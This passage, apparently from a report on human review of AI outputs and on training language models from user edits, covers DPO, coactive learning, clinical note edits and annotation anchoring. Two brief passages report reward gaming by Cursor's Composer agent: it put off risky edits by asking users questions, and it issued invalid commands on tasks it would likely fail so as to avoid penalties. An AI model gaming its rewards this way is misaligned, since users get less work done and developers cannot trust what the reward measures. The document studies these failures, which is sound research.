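Asking a model for an explanation and a fix produced slightly more false alarms, but it also gave developers a fix they could test. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% where the most thorough tests were available. Some of the fixes proposed for correct programs broke them, so developers should test a fix before accepting it.

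Even a low false alarm rate becomes a problem when bugs are rare. These figures follow from Farrag's rates for reviews with an explanation and a fix:

| Buggy programs per 100 | Buggy programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 35% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 85% |

As models write better code, developers will spend more of their reviewing time on false alarms unless the critics improve too. Explanations can make each alarm quicker to dismiss. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) looked at warnings from software that searches code for bugs without running it. Adding a model's explanation cut reviewers' average time to check a warning from about ten minutes to about three.

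Results from everyday code review are less encouraging than those from short programs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which model-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to different parts of the code. The developers found more minor issues, but they did not find additional serious ones or save time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 54% of developers said AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time. As a remedy, 55% gave the AI instructions specific to the project or team, which supply some of the context a human reviewer would have.

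### Before or after the person's own judgement

People who see a machine's answer first may anchor on it, so an obvious remedy is to have them decide before they see it. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) tried both orders in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds, at least a month apart: first without AI, then with an AI's rating of how suspicious each scan looked, and finally with the rating plus a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on.

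The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible. Radiologists followed the altered ratings this often, with each figure based on 180 readings:

| | AI's rating shown first | AI's rating shown after the radiologist's own |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| Rating and heatmap | 17.8% | 17.2% |

Deciding first offered almost no protection, since the two columns in the top row differ by only four readings. The right-hand column includes only radiologists who abandoned a correct rating of their own, while the left-hand column may also include some who would have chosen the wrong category anyway. If so, the real benefit of deciding first was even smaller.

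The heatmaps appear to have helped much more, perhaps because radiologists could see when the AI had relied on an irrelevant area. But the heatmap round always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Half of the scans showed cancer and nearly a third of the ratings were wrong, so radiologists in ordinary screening would follow bad advice far less often because they would see less of it. On the scans with unaltered ratings, accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with the rating and heatmap.

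People who change their answer after seeing an AI's output may not have looked at the case again. In *The Impact of AI on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists saw the AI's output only after rating a mammogram themselves. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that they trusted the AI more than themselves and that it had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only how confident they were, their main reason was trust in the AI.

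Deciding first also leaves a record of the radiologist's unaided judgement, so a hospital can count how often the AI led a radiologist to correct a mistake and how often it led one to abandon a right answer. The hospital could also test other changes to the display, such as naming the AI as the source, which helped the Strasbourg second readers correct more of the AI's errors.

The drawback is that the person has to do the whole task before getting any help. This is practical for a mammogram, which takes well under a minute to read, but a translator would have to write an entire translation first, which would remove most of the reason for using a machine draft. For longer work, it may be better to have the model critique the person's own version, as it was for the non-experts who wrote advertisements.

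## How edits become a training signal

Every edit leaves a record that developers can use to train a model. It has three parts: the context x (everything the model had to work from), the draft y and the edited version y′. In the dosage example, x is the German leaflet and the other two are:

> y: Take one tablet twice daily, on an empty stomach.
>
> y′: Take one tablet twice daily, not on an empty stomach.

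*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a record contains three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately. Developers can train the model to imitate y′, to prefer y′ to y, or to produce drafts that need less editing.

### Three ways to learn from one edit

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning with the edited version as the demonstration. Training minimises

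> −log π(y′|x)

where π(y′|x) is the probability that the model produces y′ from x. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Treat each word as a token, and suppose the model gives "not" a 10% chance and each of the other nine words a 90% chance. The word "not" then accounts for about 70% of the total, so training mostly makes the missing word more probable. The draft plays no part. If a translator had written the same sentence from scratch, the model would learn exactly the same thing.

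Preference learning uses both versions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), minimises

> −log σ( β·log[π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x)] − β·log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] )

π₀ is a copy of the model frozen before this training. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the corrected sentence has become since then, and the second does the same for the draft. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference into the model's implied probability that a person would prefer the correction.

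Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the corrected sentence and halves that of the draft, the chance rises to 53% when β is 0.1 and to 67% when β is 0.5. To reach 90%, training must multiply the ratio of the corrected sentence's probability to the draft's by 81 when β is 0.5, and by about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from its starting point.

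DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

Edits make unusual preference pairs because the two versions share most of their words. The opening words, "Take one tablet twice daily", cancel out of the formula because they have the same probability in both. Later shared words don't cancel, so training raises the probability of "on an empty stomach" in one sentence and lowers it in the other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, suggests that this kind of conflict is why formatting markers common to both outputs disrupted DPO. Meta left those markers out of the calculation. It also added an imitation term with a weight of 0.2, partly because DPO can make both outputs less probable, as long as the worse one falls further.

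The third method uses only the size of the edit. The user inserted one word into a nine-word draft, so the edit distance, as a fraction of the draft's length, is 1/9, or 0.11. Developers train a second model to predict this distance from x and y. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates many outputs and training favours those with a low predicted distance, but penalises moving too far from π₀. Edit distance doesn't record what the user changed, so training would penalise the harmless "twice daily" more heavily than the dangerous omission.

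The methods also treat unedited drafts differently:

| Method | Effect of inserting "not" | Effect of leaving a draft unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Makes the corrected sentence more probable | Makes the draft more probable |
| Preference | Makes the corrected sentence more probable relative to the draft | None, because the two versions are identical |
| Cost | Gives the draft a cost of 0.11 | Gives the draft a cost of zero |

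An unchanged draft may be good, or the user may not have read it carefully, and none of the methods can distinguish these cases.

### When imitation falls short

Misra and colleagues aim to explain which method suits which users. They write q(y → y′) for the chance that a user edits output y into y′. They define the optimal model as the original model with its outputs reweighted in favour of those that users would edit least. These users may leave inaccurate outputs alone, so the optimal model isn't necessarily accurate.

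They make two assumptions about users. The first is a balance condition:

> q(y → y′) / q(y′ → y) = P(y′) / P(y)

where P(y) is the probability that the optimal model produces y. If the optimal model would produce the sentence with "not" ten times as often as the one without it, then users are ten times as likely to insert the word as to delete it. The second assumption is that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some minimum chance, γ, of turning it into the best version in a single edit.

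Misra and colleagues prove from these assumptions that editing brings the outputs closer to those of the optimal model. They measure the distance between two models as the largest difference between the probabilities the models assign to the same set of outputs. One round of editing multiplies this distance by at most 1 − γ, so a user with a γ of 0.5 at least halves it, while a user with a γ of 0.1 may remove only a tenth. The result applies to the outputs as a whole, so an individual edit can still make an output worse.

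A simple example shows what the assumptions mean. Suppose each sentence has one right version and one wrong version, and the editor is the earlier one, with a repair rate of 50% and a damage rate of 5%. Repairs are ten times as likely as damage, so the optimal model must produce the right version ten times as often as the wrong one. Its error rate is therefore 1 in 11, or 9%, which is also the break-even rate. The original model must make more errors than that, because the optimal model is the original one shifted towards outputs that need less editing. In this example, the theory covers only editors who do more good than harm, and it leaves out edits that add facts the model never had.

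Imitation teaches a model to reproduce the edited outputs, including any faults users left in them. If the original drafts have a 40% error rate, this editor brings it down to 23%. A model that imitated the edited sentences perfectly would also be wrong 23% of the time, no matter how many examples it had. Misra and colleagues' guarantee for imitation therefore has one part that shrinks with more data and another that doesn't. The second part grows as γ shrinks, so imitation works worst when users improve drafts only a little.

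Developers can narrow the gap by having users edit the new model's drafts and then training again. In the example, the error rate would fall from 23% to 15%, then to 12%, and eventually settle at 9%. Misra and colleagues prove that this kind of loop approaches the optimal model.

Preference learning only requires that the edit improve the draft. Perhaps the best translation is "Take one tablet in the morning and one in the evening, with food", but the user only inserts "not". Imitation treats the edited sentence as the target, while the preference pair records only that it is better than the draft, which is true even if it is far from the best translation. With enough data, preference learning can therefore reach the optimal model even if users make only small improvements. How much data it needs depends on how well the drafts and edits cover the outputs that the new model might produce.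 For instance, neither sentence in this pair mentions food, so the model would have to learn to include "with food" from other examples.

Training a model on how much editing its outputs need can also reach the optimal model in theory. This works best when the original model already produces good outputs fairly often and the amount of editing is easy to predict.

### Experiments with simulated users

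Misra and colleagues tested imitation and DPO, but not the cost method, because the version they had analysed was too difficult to implement. They adapted two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails from notes, from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts.

The users were language models too. Qwen 3 32B edited each draft to match a list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The list depended on the type of article, and the drafting model never saw it. A "strong" user applied every preference on the list, while a "weak" user applied a random selection.

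The researchers collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails from each kind of user and trained models on them. They then measured how much a strong user edited 200 new outputs. They also combined the methods in two ways. One adds the imitation loss to the DPO loss. The other keeps all the trained models and gradually shifts towards whichever has needed the least editing so far.

The table shows the average number of changes divided by the length of the draft, which can exceed 1 when the user adds a lot of text:

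| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, imitation nearly halved the editing when the model learned from strong users but barely reduced it when the model learned from weak ones, much as the theory predicts. On emails, the difference between strong and weak users was small.

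The evidence that DPO handles partial edits better is mixed. On emails, it beat imitation and did equally well with edits from strong and weak users. On summaries, DPO trained on strong users' edits did worse than no training. Its lead over imitation with weak users' edits (0.83 against 0.93) was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of imitation, and it disappeared (0.78 against 0.77) when the researchers used a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the test user. Models trained with DPO also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring.

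The combined loss worked far better on summaries, reducing editing by 78% with strong users' edits and 62% with weak users'. On emails, it was no better than DPO, and with weak users' edits it was barely better than no training. Switching between models was never the best method, but its average was always within 0.09 of the best, so it may suit a company that doesn't know what its users will be like.

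These results are weak evidence about training on people's edits because language models played the users in both training and testing. The simulated users followed a fixed list of style preferences, whereas real editors also miss errors and add new ones. The score measures only how much the users edited, not whether the summaries were accurate. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

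### Learning from feedback that is only somewhat better

Misra and colleagues knew of no earlier theory about edits, but Shivaswamy and Joachims had analysed a closely related problem in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). In *coactive learning*, the system presents an output, the user returns a somewhat better one, and the system updates itself before the next round. The user never has to supply the best possible output or give a score. One of their examples was a user correcting a machine translation of a wiki page.

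They describe the quality of the feedback with this condition:

> U(edited) − U(draft) ≥ α·[U(best) − U(draft)] − ξ

U is the value of an output to the user, α is the share of the possible improvement that the user achieves, and ξ is a slack term for edits that fall short. Suppose a draft is worth 60 points, the best output is worth 100, and α is 0.25. The user should close at least a quarter of the 40-point gap, raising the value to at least 70. If the user instead lowers the value to 55, the edit falls 15 points short, so ξ is 15. Any edit, even a harmful one, satisfies the condition if the slack is large enough.

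Their algorithm describes each output with a list of numerical features and presents the output whose features have the highest weighted sum. After each round, it adds the features of the edited version to the weights and subtracts those of the draft. If one feature records whether a translation keeps every "not" in the source, the dosage edit raises that feature's weight by one. Features with the same value in both versions leave their weights unchanged.

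*Regret* is the difference in value between the best output and the one the system presented. After T rounds, the algorithm guarantees that

> average regret ≤ (average ξ)/α + 2·R·W/(α·√T)

where R limits the size of the feature lists and W is the size of the weights that describe what the user really values. The second part halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. If no edit needs any slack, the average regret therefore shrinks towards zero, even when every edit is only a small improvement. Small improvements do make learning slower. Users who close 5% of the gap have to supply 100 times as many edits as users who close 50% to get the same guarantee.

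The first part of the bound doesn't shrink if users keep falling short. With an α of 0.25, an average slack of one point allows a lasting regret of four points. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011), an earlier paper with the same algorithm and bound, notes that users need to meet the condition only on average, so occasional bad edits are acceptable if good ones make up for them.

Like DPO, this algorithm learns from the difference between two versions, so the user's edits don't limit how good its outputs can become. But the guarantee assumes that an output's value is a weighted sum of known features, and that users keep responding to the system's latest outputs. Neither assumption holds for a language model trained once on a fixed set of old edits.

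Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's behaviour provides this kind of feedback, using records of 16 students who had answered questions with Google. They moved the results that a student had clicked to the top of the list. The new order was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The feedback was still accurate when students received deliberately worsened results. But clicking on a useful link is much easier than correcting a text, so this doesn't show that editors need little slack.

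### How developers have used edits

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, learned from demonstrations and rankings but not from edits. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's outputs for 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a scoring model for reinforcement learning.

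Meta added an editing step for Llama 3. Annotators chose the better of two responses, and for some prompts they then improved it, either directly or by telling the model what to change. This gave Meta three responses in order of quality: edited, chosen and rejected. Meta trained a scoring model on these rankings and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 new outputs for each prompt. It then used the selected outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the edits indirectly influenced what the model learned to imitate. Because the edits were only one of many parts of the training, Llama 3's performance doesn't show how much they helped.

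Gao and colleagues used edits without changing the model's weights. Their method, CIPHER, asks a language model to describe the preference behind each edit in words, such as "bullet points". When a similar document comes up, CIPHER adds the description to the prompt. Users can read the description and correct it, which they can't do with a model's weights.

Across 200 rounds with GPT-4 as the simulated user, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. The preference descriptions had to vary by document type. Methods that learned a single preference for all documents led to more editing of summaries than no learning did.

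Gao and colleagues also ran a small test with three people, who left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% when the model was given the correct preferences from the start. The researchers told these people which preferences to apply, so even this test doesn't show how well CIPHER learns what someone actually wants.

### NVIDIA's feedback and edit data

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of edits that NVIDIA made public. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries took part. Three to five of them wrote comments on each response, and the researchers kept the three sets of comments that agreed most. Other annotators then edited the response to follow the comments. The final training set contains edits of 14,461 responses.

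Before sending responses to editors, the researchers removed those that most annotators had called "perfectly helpful", which had nothing useful to fix, and those called "not helpful", which needed a complete rewrite. The break-even error rate also supports leaving out the best responses.

At first, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. Their edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, whereas edits that followed the comments added an average of 32. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because deleting text was easier than writing it. They had the edits redone and kept the earlier ones as examples of what to avoid.

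NVIDIA used the data to train one model to comment on responses and another to edit them. The editing model's input included the draft, so it could learn to copy. After supervised fine-tuning, it returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments identified clear faults. In the dosage sentence, for example, a model that copies the draft predicts every word of the corrected version except "not", so copying already achieves a low loss. Wang and colleagues then trained a scoring model to rank good edits above bad edits and unchanged copies. Reinforcement learning with this scoring model stopped the copying.

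On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, one round of comments and editing raised the score of NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 85.0 to 87.0. A larger system, which edited several drafts and chose the best result, reached 92.7. In a small test, people preferred the larger system's output to the original model's on 16 prompts, preferred the original on 7 and saw little difference on 21. This overall preference for the larger system could be due to chance.

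The researchers also trained models to imitate the larger system's outputs. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B improved from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, but much of that gain may have come from the stronger NVIDIA model that wrote the drafts. When the NVIDIA model was trained on its own edited outputs, it improved from 85.0 to 88.4.

### Coding tools that learn from their users

Some coding products now learn from what developers do with suggestions. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes a GitHub model that predicts a developer's next change. GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, but it became too cautious and did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests contain finished changes, but not the intermediate steps or the moments when a developer should leave the code alone. Training on recordings of volunteers editing code worked better.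 GitHub later added reinforcement learning, with another model grading the suggestions, because a model trained only to imitate edits doesn't learn what a bad edit looks like.

The code editor Cursor learns from whether users accept its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%. The training therefore teaches the model when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

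Cursor applies a similar method to Composer, a coding agent that makes larger changes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. The updated agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the earlier version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Counting the code users keep is closer to the cost method than counting accepted suggestions.

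None of the three accounts describes training a model on drafts paired with users' corrected versions. Rewards are easier to collect than such pairs, but a model can find ways to earn them without doing better work. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

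## Edits that teach a model the wrong thing

Suppose a model drafts a hospital discharge summary from a patient's notes, and the doctor adds this sentence before signing:

> Potassium was 3.1 this morning, so the patient needs another blood test within a week.

The doctor had just seen the result on the laboratory's system. Whoever treats the patient next needs to know it, so the edit improves the summary. But the result wasn't in the notes that the model worked from, so training can't teach the model to work out 3.1 from them. It can teach the model that discharge summaries often contain a potassium result. If a fifth of the edited summaries contain one that the notes lack, and nothing in the notes indicates which summaries those are, a model that imitates them perfectly will invent a result for about a fifth of new patients.

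A preference pair made from this edit has the same fault, because it doesn't record where the number came from.

### Ungrounded edits in clinical notes

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 45% of the clinical notes it studied contained at least one ungrounded edit. Software had drafted each note from the conversation at an appointment, and a clinician had then edited it. The notes came from 30,000 appointments in more than 50 specialties in the United States.

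A language model flagged 57% of the notes for ungrounded edits. One of the researchers checked 20 of them by hand and agreed with 80% of the flags, so the estimate is 45.6% (57% × 80%). Because the researcher checked only 20 notes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half. The estimate also doesn't account for ungrounded edits that the model failed to flag.

Jeong and colleagues split each pair of notes into *atomic edits*, the smallest changes that serve a single purpose, and classify each one in three ways:

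| Question | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change the medical content? | Clinical or non-clinical | Changing "antibiotics" to "vancomycin" is clinical. Turning a paragraph into a list is not. |
| Does the model's input support it? (Clinical edits only) | Grounded or ungrounded | Adding a diagnosis from the notes is grounded. Adding an unrecorded conversation with the family is not. |
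| Would most clinicians make it? | Global or personal | Correcting the name of the ward is global. Preferring "y.o." to "year old" is personal. |

An ungrounded edit becomes grounded if the developers add the missing information, such as the laboratory result, to the model's input.

### Training on raw and filtered edits

Hospitals don't publish their clinicians' edits, so Jeong and colleagues simulated some. They used 5,821 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records. Three small open models each read a patient's earlier notes and drafted the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft in two steps, first changing the medical content to match the clinician's actual summary, then changing the style to match.

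Eleven nurse practitioners helped check 25 of these simulated edits. They found all 25 reasonable, and none conflicted with the clinician's summary.

GPT-5.5 filtered the edits by comparing each one with the patient's notes and classifying it. It deleted ungrounded additions, restored text that ungrounded edits had removed, and left the other edits in place. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on either the raw or the filtered summaries.

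For one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, they also tried reversing only some of the ungrounded edits:

| Training data | Agreement with clinicians' summaries (0 to 1) | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 90% | 3.39 |
| Raw edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.94 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits reversed | 0.38 | 78% | 2.21 |
| 50% reversed | 0.37 | 81% | 2.40 |
| 75% reversed | 0.38 | 83% | 2.72 |
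| All reversed | 0.37 | 88% | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits made Qwen's summaries more like the clinicians' but much less faithful to the notes. Training on filtered edits kept nearly all of the gain in similarity and restored most of the lost faithfulness. The model trained on filtered edits wrote summaries averaging 220 words, twice as long as the original model's, so there were more chances for mistakes.

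The agreement column makes filtering look slightly better than it should. Before scoring, the researchers removed unsupported details from the clinicians' summaries, so learning from the ungrounded edits could not raise a model's agreement score. This was sensible, but it meant that filtering was unlikely to lower agreement much.

The other two models also became less accurate after training on raw edits. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 2.92 to 1.95 and Gemma 3 4B from 2.32 to 2.14. With the ungrounded edits reversed, Gemma scored about 3.2, well above its original 2.32.

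Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten admissions, without knowing which model had written which, and judged how well the notes supported them:

| Training data | Better supported than the original model's summary | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits reversed | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits reversed | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Ten admissions are enough to support the finding that raw edits do harm, but too few to rank the two filters.

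Summaries that clinicians write from scratch have the same problem, because clinicians draw on what they know about the patient whether or not they start from a draft. When Jeong and colleagues trained the models on the original clinicians' summaries, all three became less faithful to the notes on every measure.

### How far the simulation resembles real editing

The simulated editor added far more than real clinicians seem to. It nearly tripled the length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 words to 305, whereas the Californian clinicians who edited AI-drafted notes mostly removed text. It also made about seven ungrounded edits to each of Llama's drafts, while an estimated fewer than half of the real notes contained any. The two kinds of note differ, but raw edits from real clinicians would probably do less damage than the simulated edits did.

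Some of the edits may also only seem ungrounded because the supporting note is missing from MIMIC-III, which doesn't include everything that clinicians could see at the time.

GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and filtered them, and a model may find its own additions easier to recognise. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering instead, Qwen's accuracy score recovered to about 2.85, compared with 3.32 when GPT-5.5 did it. Filtering still helped, but a company with real edits can expect a score closer to 2.85, or below it.

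The filter also makes mistakes. It agreed with clinicians 75% to 80% of the time about whether an edit was grounded. When classifying edits as global or personal, it agreed with the experts on 13 of 25, about the rate expected by chance. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of the 25, so part of the difficulty is in the distinction itself.

### Edits that make the output worse

Filtering for grounded edits doesn't remove every harmful edit. An editor who shortens "one tablet twice daily" to "two tablets daily" may believe the source supports the change.

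Take the editor from earlier, with a repair rate of 50% and a damage rate of 5%, and suppose that every change either fixes an error or introduces one. For every 1,000 outputs:

| Draft error rate | Edits that fix an error | Edits that introduce one | Share of edits that point the wrong way | Errors among unchanged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 29% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 47% | 5.5% |
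| 5% | 25 | 47.5 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 5 | 49.5 | 91% | 0.5% |

When the drafts have a 10% error rate, 45 of the 95 edits would teach the model a mistake. At 5%, about two-thirds would. The share exceeds half once the error rate falls below 9.1%, this editor's break-even point. So if a company keeps training on the same editor's corrections, they will become less useful as its model improves, and eventually harmful.

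The effect on imitation depends on which outputs the company keeps. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong. If the company trains on all 1,000 final outputs, 9.5% of its examples contain an error, slightly less than the 10% before editing. If it keeps only the outputs that the editor changed, on the theory that the model will learn most from them, 47% of its examples are wrong.

That choice doesn't exist in preference learning, because an unchanged output produces no pair. At a 10% error rate, 47% of the pairs have the worse version marked as better. If nothing distinguishes these pairs from the good ones, the best-fitting model would give a real correction only a 53% chance of being the preferred version. At a 5% error rate, that chance falls to 34%, so the model would learn to favour the mistakes.

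Im and Li (2025) prove in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that DPO and similar methods can still learn to rank new pairs well when some training pairs have their labels swapped at random. The result holds if the share of swapped pairs is far enough below one half, and the margin needed shrinks as the data grows. At exactly one half, the model does no better than chance on average. The proof assumes that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example form separate clusters, and clearer separation makes learning more tolerant of swapped labels.

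The number of pairs needed rises sharply as the share of reversed pairs approaches one half. Under their condition, an editor with 29% of pairs reversed would need to supply at least five times as many pairs as an editor who makes no mistakes. At 47%, the editor would need to supply at least 360 times as many.

Developers can correct for swapped labels if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one such method, robust DPO:

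> corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the pair as labelled − ε × loss with the pair reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the share of swapped pairs. The subtraction cancels the average effect of the bad pairs, but dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies the remaining random variation. The division multiplies the result by 1.25 when ε is 10% and by about 19 when it is 47%. At 50%, the formula divides by zero. The guide suggests that real annotation error rates mostly fall between 5% and 20%. This editor's ε is already above that range when a fifth of the drafts are wrong.

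Bad edits also tend to follow a pattern. An editor who likes short sentences will repeatedly damage dosing instructions in the same way, and more data from that editor reinforces the habit in the model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested a version of DPO that estimates a separate chance of error for each pair, using features such as length. It held up better than methods that assume one error rate for all pairs, and better than ordinary DPO, which deteriorated quickly as more pairs had their preferred and rejected answers swapped. The swaps were artificial, though, so the method still needs testing on people's real mistakes.

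### Outputs that nobody changed

In the table above, unchanged outputs are much more reliable than edited ones. When 10% of drafts are wrong, 5.5% of the unchanged outputs contain an error. A company that trained its model only on unchanged outputs would have better examples than one that used all the final text, but those examples would teach the model little that it couldn't already do.

This assumes that the editor read everything. If the editor approved half of the drafts unread, 7.9% of the unchanged outputs would be wrong, and the records would not show which half the editor had read. The remaining errors would also be the ones people tend to overlook, such as omissions in fluent text. Training on these outputs would make a model's noticeable errors rarer but would not reduce the ones people overlook.

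Editors may leave a draft unchanged even when it contains errors, as an experiment on AI-drafted replies to patients shows. In the experiment, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained errors (PcMED Project). According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unchanged. Since they missed about two-thirds of the errors overall, they must have edited another 20% to 30% of the erroneous drafts and left the error in. An edit to one sentence therefore doesn't show that the editor approved the others.

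An unused draft is equally ambiguous, since most of the unused drafts in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* were written for messages that nobody answered.

AI developers keep relying on users' silent behaviour because users rarely give other feedback. In the data behind *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), software developers clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 0.6% of their interactions with an AI assistant. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) instead looked for feedback in what users wrote next, such as a request for clarification. Training on the content of these replies improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

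Discarding bad examples can also teach a model the wrong thing. Cursor, the code editor whose agent learns from users' responses, at first threw away examples in which the agent had issued an invalid command. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

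### Labels that a model filled in first

Companies also ask people to correct a model's labels, such as the topic of a message or a number from a report. Other developers then use the corrected labels to train and test models. If people stay close to the model's suggestions, the labels will contain its mistakes, much as post-edited translations keep traces of the machine's wording.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this in an experiment with 410 people. In the main part, five people read each of 200 quotations from community discussions about COVID-19 in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels and others saw none.

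| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87%, depending on the display |
| GPT-4's average score when tested against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the people checking them. Llama 3.1's score rose just as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people had seen its suggestions.

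With suggestions, the majority also found 19 quotations from New Yorkers in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with four without suggestions.

Some of these changes may have been improvements. The task was subjective, people often disagreed without the suggestions, and GPT-4 may have spotted things they missed. But the higher score isn't evidence of improvement, because it would have risen whether the suggestions were good or bad. Researchers often treat agreement as a sign of quality, but agreement among the five people isn't evidence either, because it rises when everyone has seen the same suggestion. The people who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers but didn't work any faster.

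When a task has right answers, researchers can see which errors remain after people check the work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but had planted the errors themselves.

People caught 82% of typing errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Labels corrected this way would be fairly accurate on the simpler points but would still contain most of the model's mistakes about the rules, and a model trained on them would learn those mistakes.

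Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other half did, so they missed more errors but also spoiled fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was about the same (68% compared with 66%). Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find the errors and another correct them, so that rejecting a figure takes no extra work.

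A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. Because nobody did the task without suggested figures, the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors were due to anchoring and how many to the difficulty of the rules.

The simplest protection is to hide the model's answer. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrected two logic benchmarks, did not show its annotators the outputs of the models it was going to test. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a compromise: annotators saw the model's label only after recording their own. A company that did this would gain little unless it kept the first answers, because the radiologists who rated mammograms before seeing an AI's rating still abandoned correct ratings almost as often as those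 who saw the AI's rating first.

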